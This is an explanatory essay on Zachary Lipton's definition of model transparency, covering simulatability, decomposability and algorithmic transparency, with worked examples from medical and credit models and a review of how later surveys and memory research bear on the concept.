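# Lipton's Definition of Model Transparency: Simulatability and Black-Box Models

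## The claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a description of a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and returns a prediction. Researchers call a model interpretable when, roughly, people can understand how it reaches its predictions. By the mid-2010s, many researchers assumed that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton doubted this claim and asked what "interpretable" means. Lipton's strictest answer is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time.

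### Training and inference

Lipton's question concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples with known answers. For example, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses the hospital records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. The records describe each patient with 46 features, including age, heart rate, blood tests and whether the patient has asthma. The algorithm has to predict whether each patient died, and about 11 percent did.

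Training is the search for good values of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Caruana and colleagues gave their algorithms the records of 9,847 patients, and each algorithm set its model's parameters so that the predictions fit those patients' outcomes as well as possible. They kept the other 4,352 patients out of training as a test set. A model's accuracy on the test set estimates how well it will do on new patients, provided they resemble the patients in the study.

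Inference means using the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to compute a prediction from one patient's features. Simulatability concerns only inference, so nobody has to repeat the training by hand.

### Three kinds of model

A linear model predicts from a weighted sum of its features:

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features, and the parameters are the weights β₁ to βₙ plus a constant, β₀. When the answer is yes or no, the usual choice is logistic regression, which computes the same sum (call it z) and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

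p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An invented model with three features computes z = −5 + 0.05 × age + 1 × cancer − 0.5 × asthma, where cancer and asthma are 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. For an 80-year-old with asthma and no cancer, z = −5 + 4 − 0.5 = −1.5, so p is about 0.18, an 18 percent risk of death. Without asthma, z is −1 and the risk is about 27 percent. Real hospital data produced a minus sign on asthma like this one, though it looks like a mistake.

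A decision tree is a set of branching questions. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, speaks of "dropping" a case down the tree: at each node it goes left or right depending on its features, and the node where it stops holds the prediction. A small tree for pneumonia, again with invented numbers, might look like this:

```
Age over 65?
 ├─ no  → risk 4%
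 └─ yes → Blood urea nitrogen over 30?
           ├─ no  → risk 12%
           └─ yes → risk 30%
```

A decision tree's parameters are the questions, their thresholds and the values at the ends of the branches. A random forest, Breiman's preferred method, builds many such trees (50 or 100, for instance), with some randomness in each, and combines their predictions by vote.

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. With one hidden layer of m units, it first computes m intermediate numbers and then combines them:

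hⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ), for j = 1, …, m

z = c + v₁h₁ + … + vₘhₘ

The function max(0, u), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a yes/no answer, the network puts z through the same squeezing function as logistic regression. The parameters are c and all the b's, w's and v's. With 46 features and ten hidden units, the network has 481 parameters, compared with 47 for a linear model on the same data. A "deep" network has several hidden layers.

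The ReLU step lets features interact. Without it, the network would be a linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. For example, a hidden unit that computes max(0, cancer + heart failure − 1) gives 1 for a patient with both conditions and 0 for everybody else, so the effect of cancer on this unit depends on whether the patient also has heart failure. In a linear model, the weight on cancer adds the same amount to the sum for every patient who has it.

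### The claim before 2016

Statisticians were drawing this contrast long before the current wave of deep learning. Breiman wrote in 2001 that linear regression gives a fairly interpretable picture of how inputs relate to outputs but is usually less accurate than "the less interpretable neural nets". He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His evidence for the trees' interpretability grade was an anecdote about showing a large tree on delays in criminal trials to an audience of Colorado judges. One split singled out a slow district, and on the way out one judge remarked to another that the people there had been dragging their feet. The judge had learned something from one split, but that doesn't show that the judge understood the whole tree.

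Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates it as the view that algorithmic models must be complex to be accurate. Breiman chose accuracy and proposed extracting information from the complex model afterwards, because he saw interpretability as only a means of getting information. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a random forest had an error rate of 12.3 percent, compared with 17.4 percent for logistic regression, and in Breiman's analysis it was also better for identifying which measurements mattered. But his biostatistician friends told him, "Doctors can interpret logistic regression," and said that doctors given the choice would take the model they could interpret.

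A decade later, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) made the same ranking the basis of a research programme in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*. Lipton cites this paper for the claim that linear models are preferable to deep networks because people can interpret them. Lou and colleagues used "interpretability" to mean that users can understand what each feature contributes to a prediction. They proposed using generalized additive models, which replace each term βᵢxᵢ of the linear sum with a curve fᵢ(xᵢ) of any shape. The curve for age, for example, can rise, flatten and fall, and a user can see it on a graph. Each curve involves only one feature.

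Lou and colleagues tested accuracy thoroughly but did not test intelligibility. Across eleven real datasets, with the error of an older kind of additive model set to 1.00, the average error was 1.45 for linear models, 0.95 for their best additive model and 0.84 for random forests. For intelligibility, their summary table gives three plus signs to linear models, two to additive models and one to "full complexity" models, and no users took part in the grading. They recognized at least one limit to these grades, noting that even linear models lose intelligibility once they have hundreds of terms.

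### Who wanted interpretable models

The standard example in medicine is a large project from the mid-1990s that, as Caruana and colleagues tell it, compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The project still chose logistic regression.

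The reason came from another method on trial, which produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The researchers had not found the rule inside the neural networks, but they inferred that a more accurate model trained on the same data must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair it, but they worried about patterns they had no way of spotting, such as a similar one for pregnant women. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight with the wrong sign, and someone could change the sign.

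A rejected loan applicant may also want to know why, either to do better next time or to contest a mistake. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason, according to the 2018 text of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. *InterACT Lisbon*, a conference report on FICO's site, likewise describes the company's scorecards as additive models that are both predictive and "explicable".

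Criminal justice had used simple models the longest. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) trace forecasts of reoffending back to the 1920s. Many of the tools in use are point scores, which an official can work out without a computer or calculator by adding, subtracting and multiplying a few small numbers. Such simulatable models were in everyday use well before Lipton introduced the term. Criminologists had meanwhile begun to adopt random forests, which Zeng and colleagues criticized as black boxes, meaning that their complexity makes it hard to understand how the inputs produce the outcome.

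They also questioned whether anyone needed the complexity. They trained point scores to predict arrests within three years, using records of 33,796 prisoners released in 1994 with 48 yes/no features each, and found the scores were often as accurate as the most powerful black-box models. Cynthia Rudin, one of the three, later called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argued that for structured data with meaningful features, complex and simple models often show no significant difference in performance. This directly challenges Breiman's dilemma, but not the assumption that simple models are the interpretable ones, which Rudin shares.

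### From "Myth" to "Mythos"

In April 2015, as a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, Lipton published *The Myth of Model Interpretability* on the website KDnuggets. It challenges the popular claim that simple statistical models such as logistic regression are interpretable, whereas neural networks are black boxes, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but can't reason about what happens in between. To check how common this idea was, Lipton searched Google for "neural network black box" and got 2,410,000 results. "Logistic regression black box" got 600,000, most of which mentioned logistic regression only as the interpretable alternative. Search counts are crude evidence, since they also depend on how much people write about each method, but few people would dispute that the idea was popular.

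Lipton first questioned the claim because linear models can have very many features. If a diabetes model had a handful of features, one could briefly summarize each prediction (high sugar intake raised the risk, exercise lowered it a little). If it had a million, with the evidence spread across all of them, a summary that named the top few might not accurately describe what the model did. Lipton also doubted that the weights themselves are always easy to interpret. If the features include both sugar intake and blood glucose, training will shift weight towards blood glucose because it is the better predictor. The weight on sugar intake, which one would expect to be positive, may then no longer mean what it seems to mean.

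The article settled little and ended with questions about why people want interpretability, which notion of it applies, what techniques might deliver it and what people are willing to give up for it. The academic paper took these up. Lipton posted *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* online in June 2016 and presented it at a workshop on human interpretability at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning in New York. A longer version followed, and the Association for Computing Machinery printed the essay twice, in the May–June 2018 issue of its magazine *ACM Queue* (Lipton, 2018) and in *Communications of the ACM* that October. The versions make the same argument in different words. For example, the workshop paper includes a linear model with 20 parameters as one that most people could simulate, and the *Communications* text omits it.

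### When predictions are not enough

Lipton noticed that papers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. After reading the literature, Lipton concluded that the term "holds no agreed upon meaning", even though researchers used it as a technical term. This was one person's reading, not a systematic count, but Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim came to much the same view in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. They also described a common practice in which researchers first claim that a class of models is interpretable, then present algorithms for finding the best model within it. Their examples include Lou and colleagues' additive models.

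Lacking a definition of interpretability, Lipton considered why people want it. People usually grade a model using only its predictions and the true answers. Lipton inferred that when they also ask for an interpretation, they probably have some aim that the grade doesn't capture.

The asthma rule is an example. Patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so the rule was correct on the test set, and a model that had learned it would score better. The rule would cause problems only once doctors acted on the predictions and changed the care. Credit scoring has a similar weakness. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending, and a model's accuracy on past borrowers doesn't show how many future borrowers will do this.

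Other aims cannot be measured. An employer may want a hiring model to be ethical, legal and good at identifying productive people, but no one knows how to write a function that measures ethics. A police department may trust a model to forecast crime accurately and still worry that it will send officers back to neighbourhoods they already over-police. Scientists often want to find causes, but supervised learning only finds associations. Sometimes a model only advises a person, who would like more from it than a prediction, such as a few similar past cases.

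The inference doesn't always hold. Lipton notes that some people may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no further purpose. Trust is similarly ambiguous. If it only means confidence that a model will perform well, a good enough test score should be enough to establish it, and interpretability adds nothing.

These aims have little in common except that a test score doesn't measure them, so there is no reason to expect one property of a model to serve them all. A doctor looking for a dangerous rule needs to see inside the model, while a doctor who wants a second opinion on a tumour may need only a few similar cases. Lipton therefore asked that anyone who calls a model interpretable first fix a specific definition, and proposed two families of definitions. Transparency means understanding how the model works, and simulatability is its strictest form.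 Post-hoc explanation means information that people draw from a model after it has been trained. On this view, whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks depends on which definition one picks.

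## Three levels of transparency, and explanation after the fact

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency has three levels, depending on whether a person understands the whole model, its parts or its training procedure. Simulatability means that a person can run the whole model from input to prediction. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it converges to a unique solution.

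Lipton admits that the line between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not sharp. Some post-hoc techniques are meant to show what a model's individual parameters do, which is part of how the model works.

### Explanation after the fact

A post-hoc explanation need not show how the model works. Lipton describes four common kinds:

- A text explanation gives reasons in words, often written by a second model. Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and another to produce explanations like those that human players had given.
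- A visualization turns what a model has learned into a picture. Mordvintsev and colleagues altered images so as to strengthen the response of chosen units in an image classifier. Dog faces appeared across the images, probably because the training set contained many animals.
- A local explanation covers one case and its close surroundings. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed. Ribeiro and colleagues instead fit a small linear model to the complex model's predictions near the case.
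- An explanation by example points to similar cases. For a tumour classified as malignant, it might show the known tumours that produce the most similar values in the network's hidden units.

Explaining a model after the fact lets developers keep their most accurate model, much as Breiman had proposed for random forests. But the explanation may be plausible and wrong. Krening and colleagues' second model learned to match what people had said, so its explanations may not describe how the first model chose its actions. Changing a single pixel may make a saliency map look very different. Lipton compares the problem to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" but journalists and social scientists have found racial or gender discrimination in those decisions.

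The risk grows when developers tune explanations to satisfy users, because a method can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. In the 2018 version, Lipton adds that the literature had no rigorous standard of correctness for text or visual explanations, and that researchers sometimes asked people which ones they preferred. Lipton therefore argues that someone who claims a model is transparent can show it directly, but someone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its purpose and give evidence that it achieves that purpose.

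### Decomposability

A decision tree is decomposable if a person can put every node into words, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In a linear model, a person can describe each weight as the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. Lipton identifies decomposability with what Lou and colleagues called intelligibility.

*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) illustrates why people want transparency. Its goal is a decision tree whose splits correspond to specific patterns in a DNA sequence. A biologist could then compare each split with known biology and plan an experiment that edits the pattern.

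The inputs need meanings too. If a bank hides its column names and calls them V1 to V5, nobody can explain what the weight on V3 stands for. Heavily engineered features, such as a product of several transformed measurements, cause the same problem. Linear models have this problem more often than neural networks, because they often need such features to predict as well, while networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data. Lipton cites joint work with Kale and Wetzel on clinical records, in which linear models came close to recurrent neural networks (networks that read a sequence step by step) only by giving up decomposability.

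Even when every feature has a plain name, the weights can be fragile. Some changes in the weights are harmless. A model that multiplies age in years by 0.05 makes the same predictions as one that multiplies age in decades by 0.5, so the size of a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the units. A change of sign is more serious. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

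Invented numbers show how this happens. Take 1,000 older people, of whom 800 are vaccinated, and 1,000 younger people, of whom 200 are. Suppose that vaccination lowers the risk of flu by 3 percentage points in both groups:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% of 800 = 80 cases | 13% of 200 = 26 cases |
| Younger | 1% of 200 = 2 cases | 4% of 800 = 32 cases |
| Together | 82 of 1,000 = 8.2% | 58 of 1,000 = 5.8% |

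A linear model with vaccination as its only feature learns

risk (%) = 5.8 + 2.4 × vaccinated

and a model that also has a feature for being older learns

risk (%) = 4 − 3 × vaccinated + 9 × older

Both models fit the data correctly. The weight is +2.4 in the first because vaccination partly stands in for age.

The same reversal occurs in real records. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder, 2015) reviews 23 studies of flu vaccination. One of them, by Mangtani and colleagues, used British general-practice records of people aged 65 and over. Before adjustment, the odds ratio for hospital admission was 1.18, meaning the odds were 18 percent higher among the vaccinated. After adjustment for age, risk status and repeat prescriptions, it was 0.79. In a logistic regression, the weight on a yes/no feature is the logarithm of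 its odds ratio, so the weights would be +0.17 and −0.24. *Determinants of vaccination uptake, and influenza vaccine effectiveness* (2019) covers elderly people in Treviso, Italy. In the 2014–15 season, the rate of flu-related admission among the vaccinated was 1.67 times the rate among the unvaccinated before adjustment and 0.88 times after it.

Reversals this large were unusual. In most of the studies that Remschmidt and colleagues reviewed, adjustment changed the estimate but not its direction. But the adjusted estimate may also be misleading. Nine of the 23 studies still found a significant "effect" of vaccination outside the flu season, when there was almost no flu to prevent. This is probably because healthier people are more willing to get vaccinated, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction from age and illness. In Treviso, the adjusted ratio was 0.87 before the 2014–15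 season, almost the same as during it.

A closely related feature can also distort a weight, as blood glucose did to the weight on sugar intake in Lipton's diabetes example. *Scope of Interpretability*, part of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, describes a model of house prices that already includes floor area. The number of rooms gets a negative weight in this model because buyers may prefer fewer, bigger rooms. The weight makes sense only when comparing homes of equal size. A person can interpret each weight of a linear model, but only by taking the other features into account, which weakens the idea that the parts can be understood one at a time.

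### Algorithmic transparency

Linear models do best at this level. Lipton's reason is that people understand the shape of their error surface, which is the graph of the training error for every possible setting of the parameters. With one feature and one weight β, the squared error over the training cases is

L(β) = Σ(yᵢ − βxᵢ)² = Aβ² − 2Bβ + C

where A = Σxᵢ², B = Σxᵢyᵢ and C = Σyᵢ². Unless every xᵢ is zero, A is positive, so the graph is a parabola that opens upwards. It has exactly one lowest point, at β = B/A. With more features the parabola becomes a bowl, again with one lowest point, provided that no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others. (If the data list height in both centimetres and inches, training can shift weight from one to the other without changing any prediction, and the solution is no longer unique.)

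The proof doesn't depend on what the data are about, so it also covers unseen datasets. Lipton suggests that this may give some confidence in a system that retrains itself automatically on new data. That confidence applies only to the procedure, because the unique solution can still contain a dangerous pattern, such as the asthma weight in the pneumonia model.

Neural networks have no such guarantee, even when they are tiny. Suppose the network is ŷ = v × max(0, wx), and the data follow y = 2x with x always positive. The settings w = 1, v = 2 and w = 2, v = 1 both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, at w = v = 1.5, the network predicts 2.25x instead of 2x, so the error surface has a ridge between two low points and is not a single bowl. If training starts at w = −1, the hidden unit outputs zero for every case. Small changes to w or v then make no difference to the predictions, so an algorithm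 that takes small downhill steps never moves.

Training large networks often works very well, but Lipton complained that nobody understood why or could guarantee that it would work on a new problem.

*Scope of Interpretability* uses the term in the same sense and distinguishes it from understanding a model. For example, someone may know that image classification networks learn to detect edges in their lowest layers. They would then know something about what the algorithm tends to produce, without necessarily understanding any particular trained network or any of its predictions.

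### No level implies another

A model can have any one of the three properties and lack either of the others, so the levels don't form a hierarchy, even though Lipton calls simulatability the strictest.

Consider a linear model with five anonymous features:

ŷ = 2 + 3V₁ − V₂ + 0.5V₃ + 4V₄ − 2V₅

For the input (1, 2, 4, 0, 3), the prediction is 2 + 3 − 2 + 2 + 0 − 6 = −1. A person can do this in under a minute, so the model is simulatable. It is not decomposable, because nobody knows what V₁ to V₅ represent.

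A program might find a decision tree with three plain questions about age and blood tests by starting from random trees, making random changes and keeping whatever predicted better. A person can run the tree and explain each question, but two runs of the program may end with different trees, and nobody can say beforehand how good the result will be. An exhaustive search through all trees of that size might have returned the same tree and proved that no other tree of that size fits the training data better. Algorithmic transparency therefore depends on how the model was made, and a person can't establish it by inspecting the finished tree.

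The third case is a linear spam filter with 10,000 features, each counting how often one word appears in an email. Its inputs and weights have plain meanings (with the reservations above), and its training has a unique solution if no word count is a weighted sum of others. Nobody could work out the prediction for a long email by hand in reasonable time if they had to look up and count most of its words.

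| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-term linear model, anonymous features | yes | no | yes |
| Three-question tree from a random search | yes | yes | no |
| Linear spam filter with 10,000 word counts | no | yes | yes |

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a person can interpret a model's components without understanding the whole model.

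### How later surveys nested the levels

In the best-known revision of Lipton's scheme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 publications and kept his three terms, but made each level include the ones below it. Algorithmic transparency is at the bottom, decomposability in the middle and simulatability at the top, so a simulatable model must also have the other two properties. They also expanded the list of post-hoc explanations to six kinds, adding simplification (building a simpler model that imitates the original) and feature relevance (scoring how much each feature influences the output).

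At the same time, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues redefined algorithmic transparency as a user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to its output. This definition is about inference, whereas Lipton's was about training. Yet they kept Lipton's example, and wrote that understanding a linear model's error surface lets the user understand how the model will act in every situation. That doesn't follow, because the error surface shows how well different weights fit the training data. To find out what the trained model will do with a new patient, the user needs the weights themselves.

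The new meaning makes half of the nesting true almost by definition, since a person who can carry out every calculation has followed the path from input to output. Under Lipton's meaning, the three-question tree is a counterexample to that half. The other half holds only because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require readable inputs for simulatability. In their summary table, a linear model is simulatable if its features are "human readable" and interact as little as possible. This excludes the five-term model with anonymous features, even though anyone can calculate its output.

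They then rate each type of model on these levels according to its complexity. A small decision tree is simulatable. A tree too big for a person to run is only decomposable, and an even bigger one that uses complex relationships between features is only algorithmically transparent. Ordinary multi-layer neural networks fail at all three levels.

Belle and Papantonis (2020) presented this version to industry practitioners in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*. Their example of algorithmic transparency is the k-nearest-neighbours method, which finds the stored cases most similar to a new one and predicts the most common answer among them. They argue that the method qualifies because its procedure is clear. But the calculation inside a neural network is also a definite procedure that a programmer can write down in a few lines. To exclude networks, Belle and Papantonis point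 to the networks' elusive loss function and to the fact that training only approximates a solution. Those are facts about training, so they still rely partly on the old definition. In their table, decision trees are algorithmically transparent because people can understand the model by "traversing" the tree, which is hard to tell apart from simulating it.

Other papers use the terms in different ways. *Greybox XAI* (2022) repeats the nested version, from least to most transparent. *NEWRON* (2021) combines the two meanings, so that the user must understand both how the algorithm generates the parameters and how the model produces its output. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) considers only training and whether it can be investigated mathematically. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) has each level include the preceding one but lists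 simulatability first, which, read literally, reverses the order of the levels. The 2026 paper on DNA sequences requires simulatability and decomposability as separate criteria and does not mention algorithmic transparency.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, still uses the input-to-output meaning. It defines algorithmically transparent models as those whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. It credits the framework to Lipton and to Molnar and colleagues, although neither defines the term this way. It also gives each method one main label instead of treating the levels as a ladder. Decision trees count as simulatable, k-nearest neighbours as algorithmically transparent, and linear models, Lipton's standard example of algorithmic transparency,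 as decomposable.

The revised scheme does have advantages. A single ranking is convenient for a survey that has to sort hundreds of methods. It also reflects the effect of size, since people usually lose the ability to run a growing tree by hand before they lose the ability to read its questions. The new meaning also names a useful kind of understanding. Nobody could work out a nearest-neighbour prediction by hand from 100,000 stored patient records, but a doctor can easily grasp the rule behind it.

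The drawback is that the ladder no longer separates a model's size from the meaning of its features. A tiny model with unreadable features ranks at the bottom beside an enormous one, although the first needs better documentation and the second needs to be smaller. The ladder also no longer has a term for understanding the training. Billa and colleagues' comparison includes two kinds of decision tree. The standard algorithm picks each question greedily, without checking whether a different choice would have led to a better tree overall. The other, called GOSDT, searches for trees that are provably optimal on yes/no features, and can take up to a hundred times as long to train. The classification labels both "simulatability" and omits the proof of optimality, which is what algorithmic transparency originally referred to.

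## The simulatability test, part by part

Lipton's definition of simulatability has two parts. First, a model is transparent in the strictest sense "if a person can contemplate the entire model at once", which suggests that interpretable models are simple. Second, the person must be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton treats the second part as an illustration of the first, but people can often do one without the other.

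An accountant can add up a column of 500 figures while keeping no more than two or three in mind at a time. The opposite case is a rule such as "start with x and replace it with 3.9 × x × (1 − x), ten thousand times". It has one parameter, and anyone who knows some algebra can grasp it at a glance. But each replacement takes one subtraction and two multiplications, so the whole run takes 30,000 steps.

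Later researchers often merge the two demands. Billa and colleagues call a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and also calculate its output. They enforce this for standard decision trees by limiting the depth. A depth limit keeps the calculation for each prediction short, but the tree can still be far too big to inspect at once.

### The person and their tools

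Lipton writes only "a person" or "a human", without mentioning skill or training, so anyone who applies the test has to decide what skill and training to assume. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited people with at least a high-school education and laid out the calculations to require only arithmetic. They had in mind users such as a defence attorney who wants to check that a client's risk score is correct. An attorney can multiply and add but may not know what a ReLU is, so whether they can run a small neural network depends partly on how the calculations are laid out.

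Research on passwords offers a more exact way to write the definition. *Towards Human Computable Passwords* concerns functions that users work out in their heads, and *Towards Human Computable Passwords* (2014) calls a function computable for a particular user if that user can reliably evaluate it within a stated number of seconds. For sufficiently simple procedures, the time is

time = γ × number of operations

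where γ is the number of seconds the user needs for one simple operation. It differs from user to user and usually falls with practice. Simulatability could take the same form, so that a model is simulatable for a certain person within a certain time. Lipton's version leaves out both, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it passes.

The definition gives this person the input and the parameters. They also need to know the form of the model, because a list of 22 numbers doesn't show which ones to multiply together. Lipton doesn't mention this, presumably because it seemed obvious. Many models also rescale their inputs, for example by subtracting the average age from a patient's age and dividing by the typical spread. If the person starts from the hospital record, these conversions are part of the work too.

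Lipton doesn't say whether the person may use a calculator, or even paper. Belle and Papantonis imagine a person working out the decision "simply by thought". Slack and colleagues define simulation as running the model "independently of a computer", but they allow for a calculator, and their instructions for logistic regression suggested typing the last step into Google's search bar. That step is the squeezing function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which few people can calculate in their heads. Without tools, then, almost nobody could calculate the probability from a logistic regression with even one feature, although people could often tell whether it is above one half, since that depends only on whether z is positive.

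### What counts as a calculation

In a decision tree, "every calculation" covers only the questions on the path from the root to the leaf the case reaches, because the prediction doesn't use the other branches.

The phrase also rules out guessing. Someone who sees one very high blood test result and concludes that the model must predict death may well be right, but they haven't calculated the output. Skipping a multiplication by zero seems harmless, since the result is certain. Rounding is harder to judge. Slack and colleagues showed weights with at most two decimals and used 2.7 for e. This rounding could change a yes/no answer only if the model's output were close to the threshold.

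Comparing models by operation count requires deciding what counts as an elementary step. According to Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each published an influential account of efficient computation in 1965, and both remarked on how hard it is to say what a single step is.

The number of operations in a decision tree can differ by a factor of about three depending on what counts as an operation. If only comparisons count, a case that passes through five questions takes five operations. Slack and colleagues used a computer to count the operations it performed while running the model. At each question it fetched a value, checked whether the branch had ended and made the comparison. With two more operations at the end, a path of five questions took 17 operations and a path of ten took 32. A person who can see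 the tree doesn't need to check whether a branch has ended, so counting only comparisons is probably closer to human work. A threefold difference is small when one model takes a thousand times as much work as another, but it could determine whether a person finishes within a minute.

### Holding a whole model in mind

Research on short-term memory is relevant to the demand that a person contemplate the entire model at once. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and repeated it back. They could repeat about nine binary digits but only about five one-syllable words. A word carries far more information than a binary digit, so the gap should have been much bigger if the amount of information were the limit. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of "chunks", or units already familiar to the person.

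People can therefore hold more by building bigger chunks. Miller describes how the psychologist Sidney Smith practised translating groups of binary digits into single numbers, such as 101 into 5. After a lot of drill, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

Seven may be too high. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed a large body of evidence and put the typical limit at about four chunks, though Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, report that researchers still disagree. Estimates from one common task, in which people briefly see coloured squares and must notice whether one has changed, are often between three and four. Other tasks have given averages above six. Researchers disagree partly about what to count. Morra and colleagues compared the coloured-squares task with one that usually gives higher estimates, and found a difference of about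 one unit. They concluded that both tasks use the same capacity, but that the coloured-squares procedure itself takes up one unit.

On a literal reading, these limits mean a person could contemplate very little at once. A linear model with five features already has six parameters, and the person also has to remember which feature each weight belongs to and what to do with the numbers. Almost nobody could contemplate a model with ten features at once unless they had memorized it.

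The experiments didn't use machine-learning models, though, and a person normally has the model in front of them. Lipton attributes the same notion to Ribeiro and colleagues, who call a model interpretable if it is easy to show to the user in pictures or text. A printed page can hold a tree with 30 questions, and the reader can look back at any of them. If "at once" means "on one page", many more models pass the test, but the reader is then contemplating only a few parts at a time.

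Chunking also makes the test's result depend on what the person knows. A doctor who sees weights for urea and creatinine may group them as measures of kidney function and remember one thing instead of two. Nobody can do this with anonymous features called V1 and V2. Decomposability and simulatability are separate properties, but meaningful parts probably make it easier to keep a whole model in mind.

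People also struggle to understand interactions among more than a few features. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) describes an experiment in which people interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the values of the others. They were significantly slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The researchers had chosen problems that people couldn't easily split into smaller ones. The features in a linear model don't interact, so a person can consider them one by one. In a tree, however, the effect of age may depend on the answers to four earlier questions. A person could run such a tree easily and still be unable to picture how the five features interact.

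Stepping through a model requires a person to remember much less. To calculate a weighted sum, they read a weight and a feature from the page, multiply them and add the product to a running total, so they never have to keep more than a few numbers in mind at a time. *Towards Human Computable Passwords* bases its time estimate on procedures like this, which require holding only three values in memory.

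A person needs paper for anything longer or more complicated. Short-term memory lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing its contents, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. At five seconds per operation, an intermediate result would be gone after three or four more operations. Rehearsing it while doing other arithmetic is difficult. In an experiment by Chen and Cowan, cited in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who were prevented from silently repeating a list recalled only about three chunks. To work through a neural network with several hidden layers, a person has to keep the results of one layer while calculating the next, so they would almost certainly have to write them down.

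### Size and work per prediction

Lipton noticed that a decision tree can be very big and still take little time to run, and suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. Size limits whether a person can contemplate the model, and computation limits whether they can step through it, so the subtypes correspond closely to the two demands in the definition.

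In a full binary tree of depth 10, every path passes through ten questions and ends in a prediction. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 nodes, of which 1,023 are questions and 1,024 are predictions. Working out the prediction for one case takes only ten of the 1,023 questions, less than 1 percent. Adding a level would roughly double the size of the tree but add only one question to each path.

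In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino explain that the AI researcher Donald Michie had studied a similar trade-off in chess long before Lipton's paper. In the 1970s, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs computed a table of about 4 million entries, one for each position in endgames with king and queen against king and rook. A program could play these endgames perfectly by looking up each move in the table. At the other extreme, a very short program could contain just the rules of chess and work out the consequences of every possible move. It would need hardly any memory but an enormous amount of calculation.

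A person could use the table if somebody printed it like a telephone directory. They could find an entry by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which would take up to 22 comparisons, or just under two minutes at five seconds each. A computer needs one look-up. Nobody could do the calculations for the short program, because most positions are many moves from the end and human short-term memory fails after a few. Michie called the table "human-executable" and the short program "human-intelligible", and looked for programs in between that were both, in a region he called the human window. So he treated being able to run a program and being able to understand it as separate properties, which matters for what simulatability can establish.

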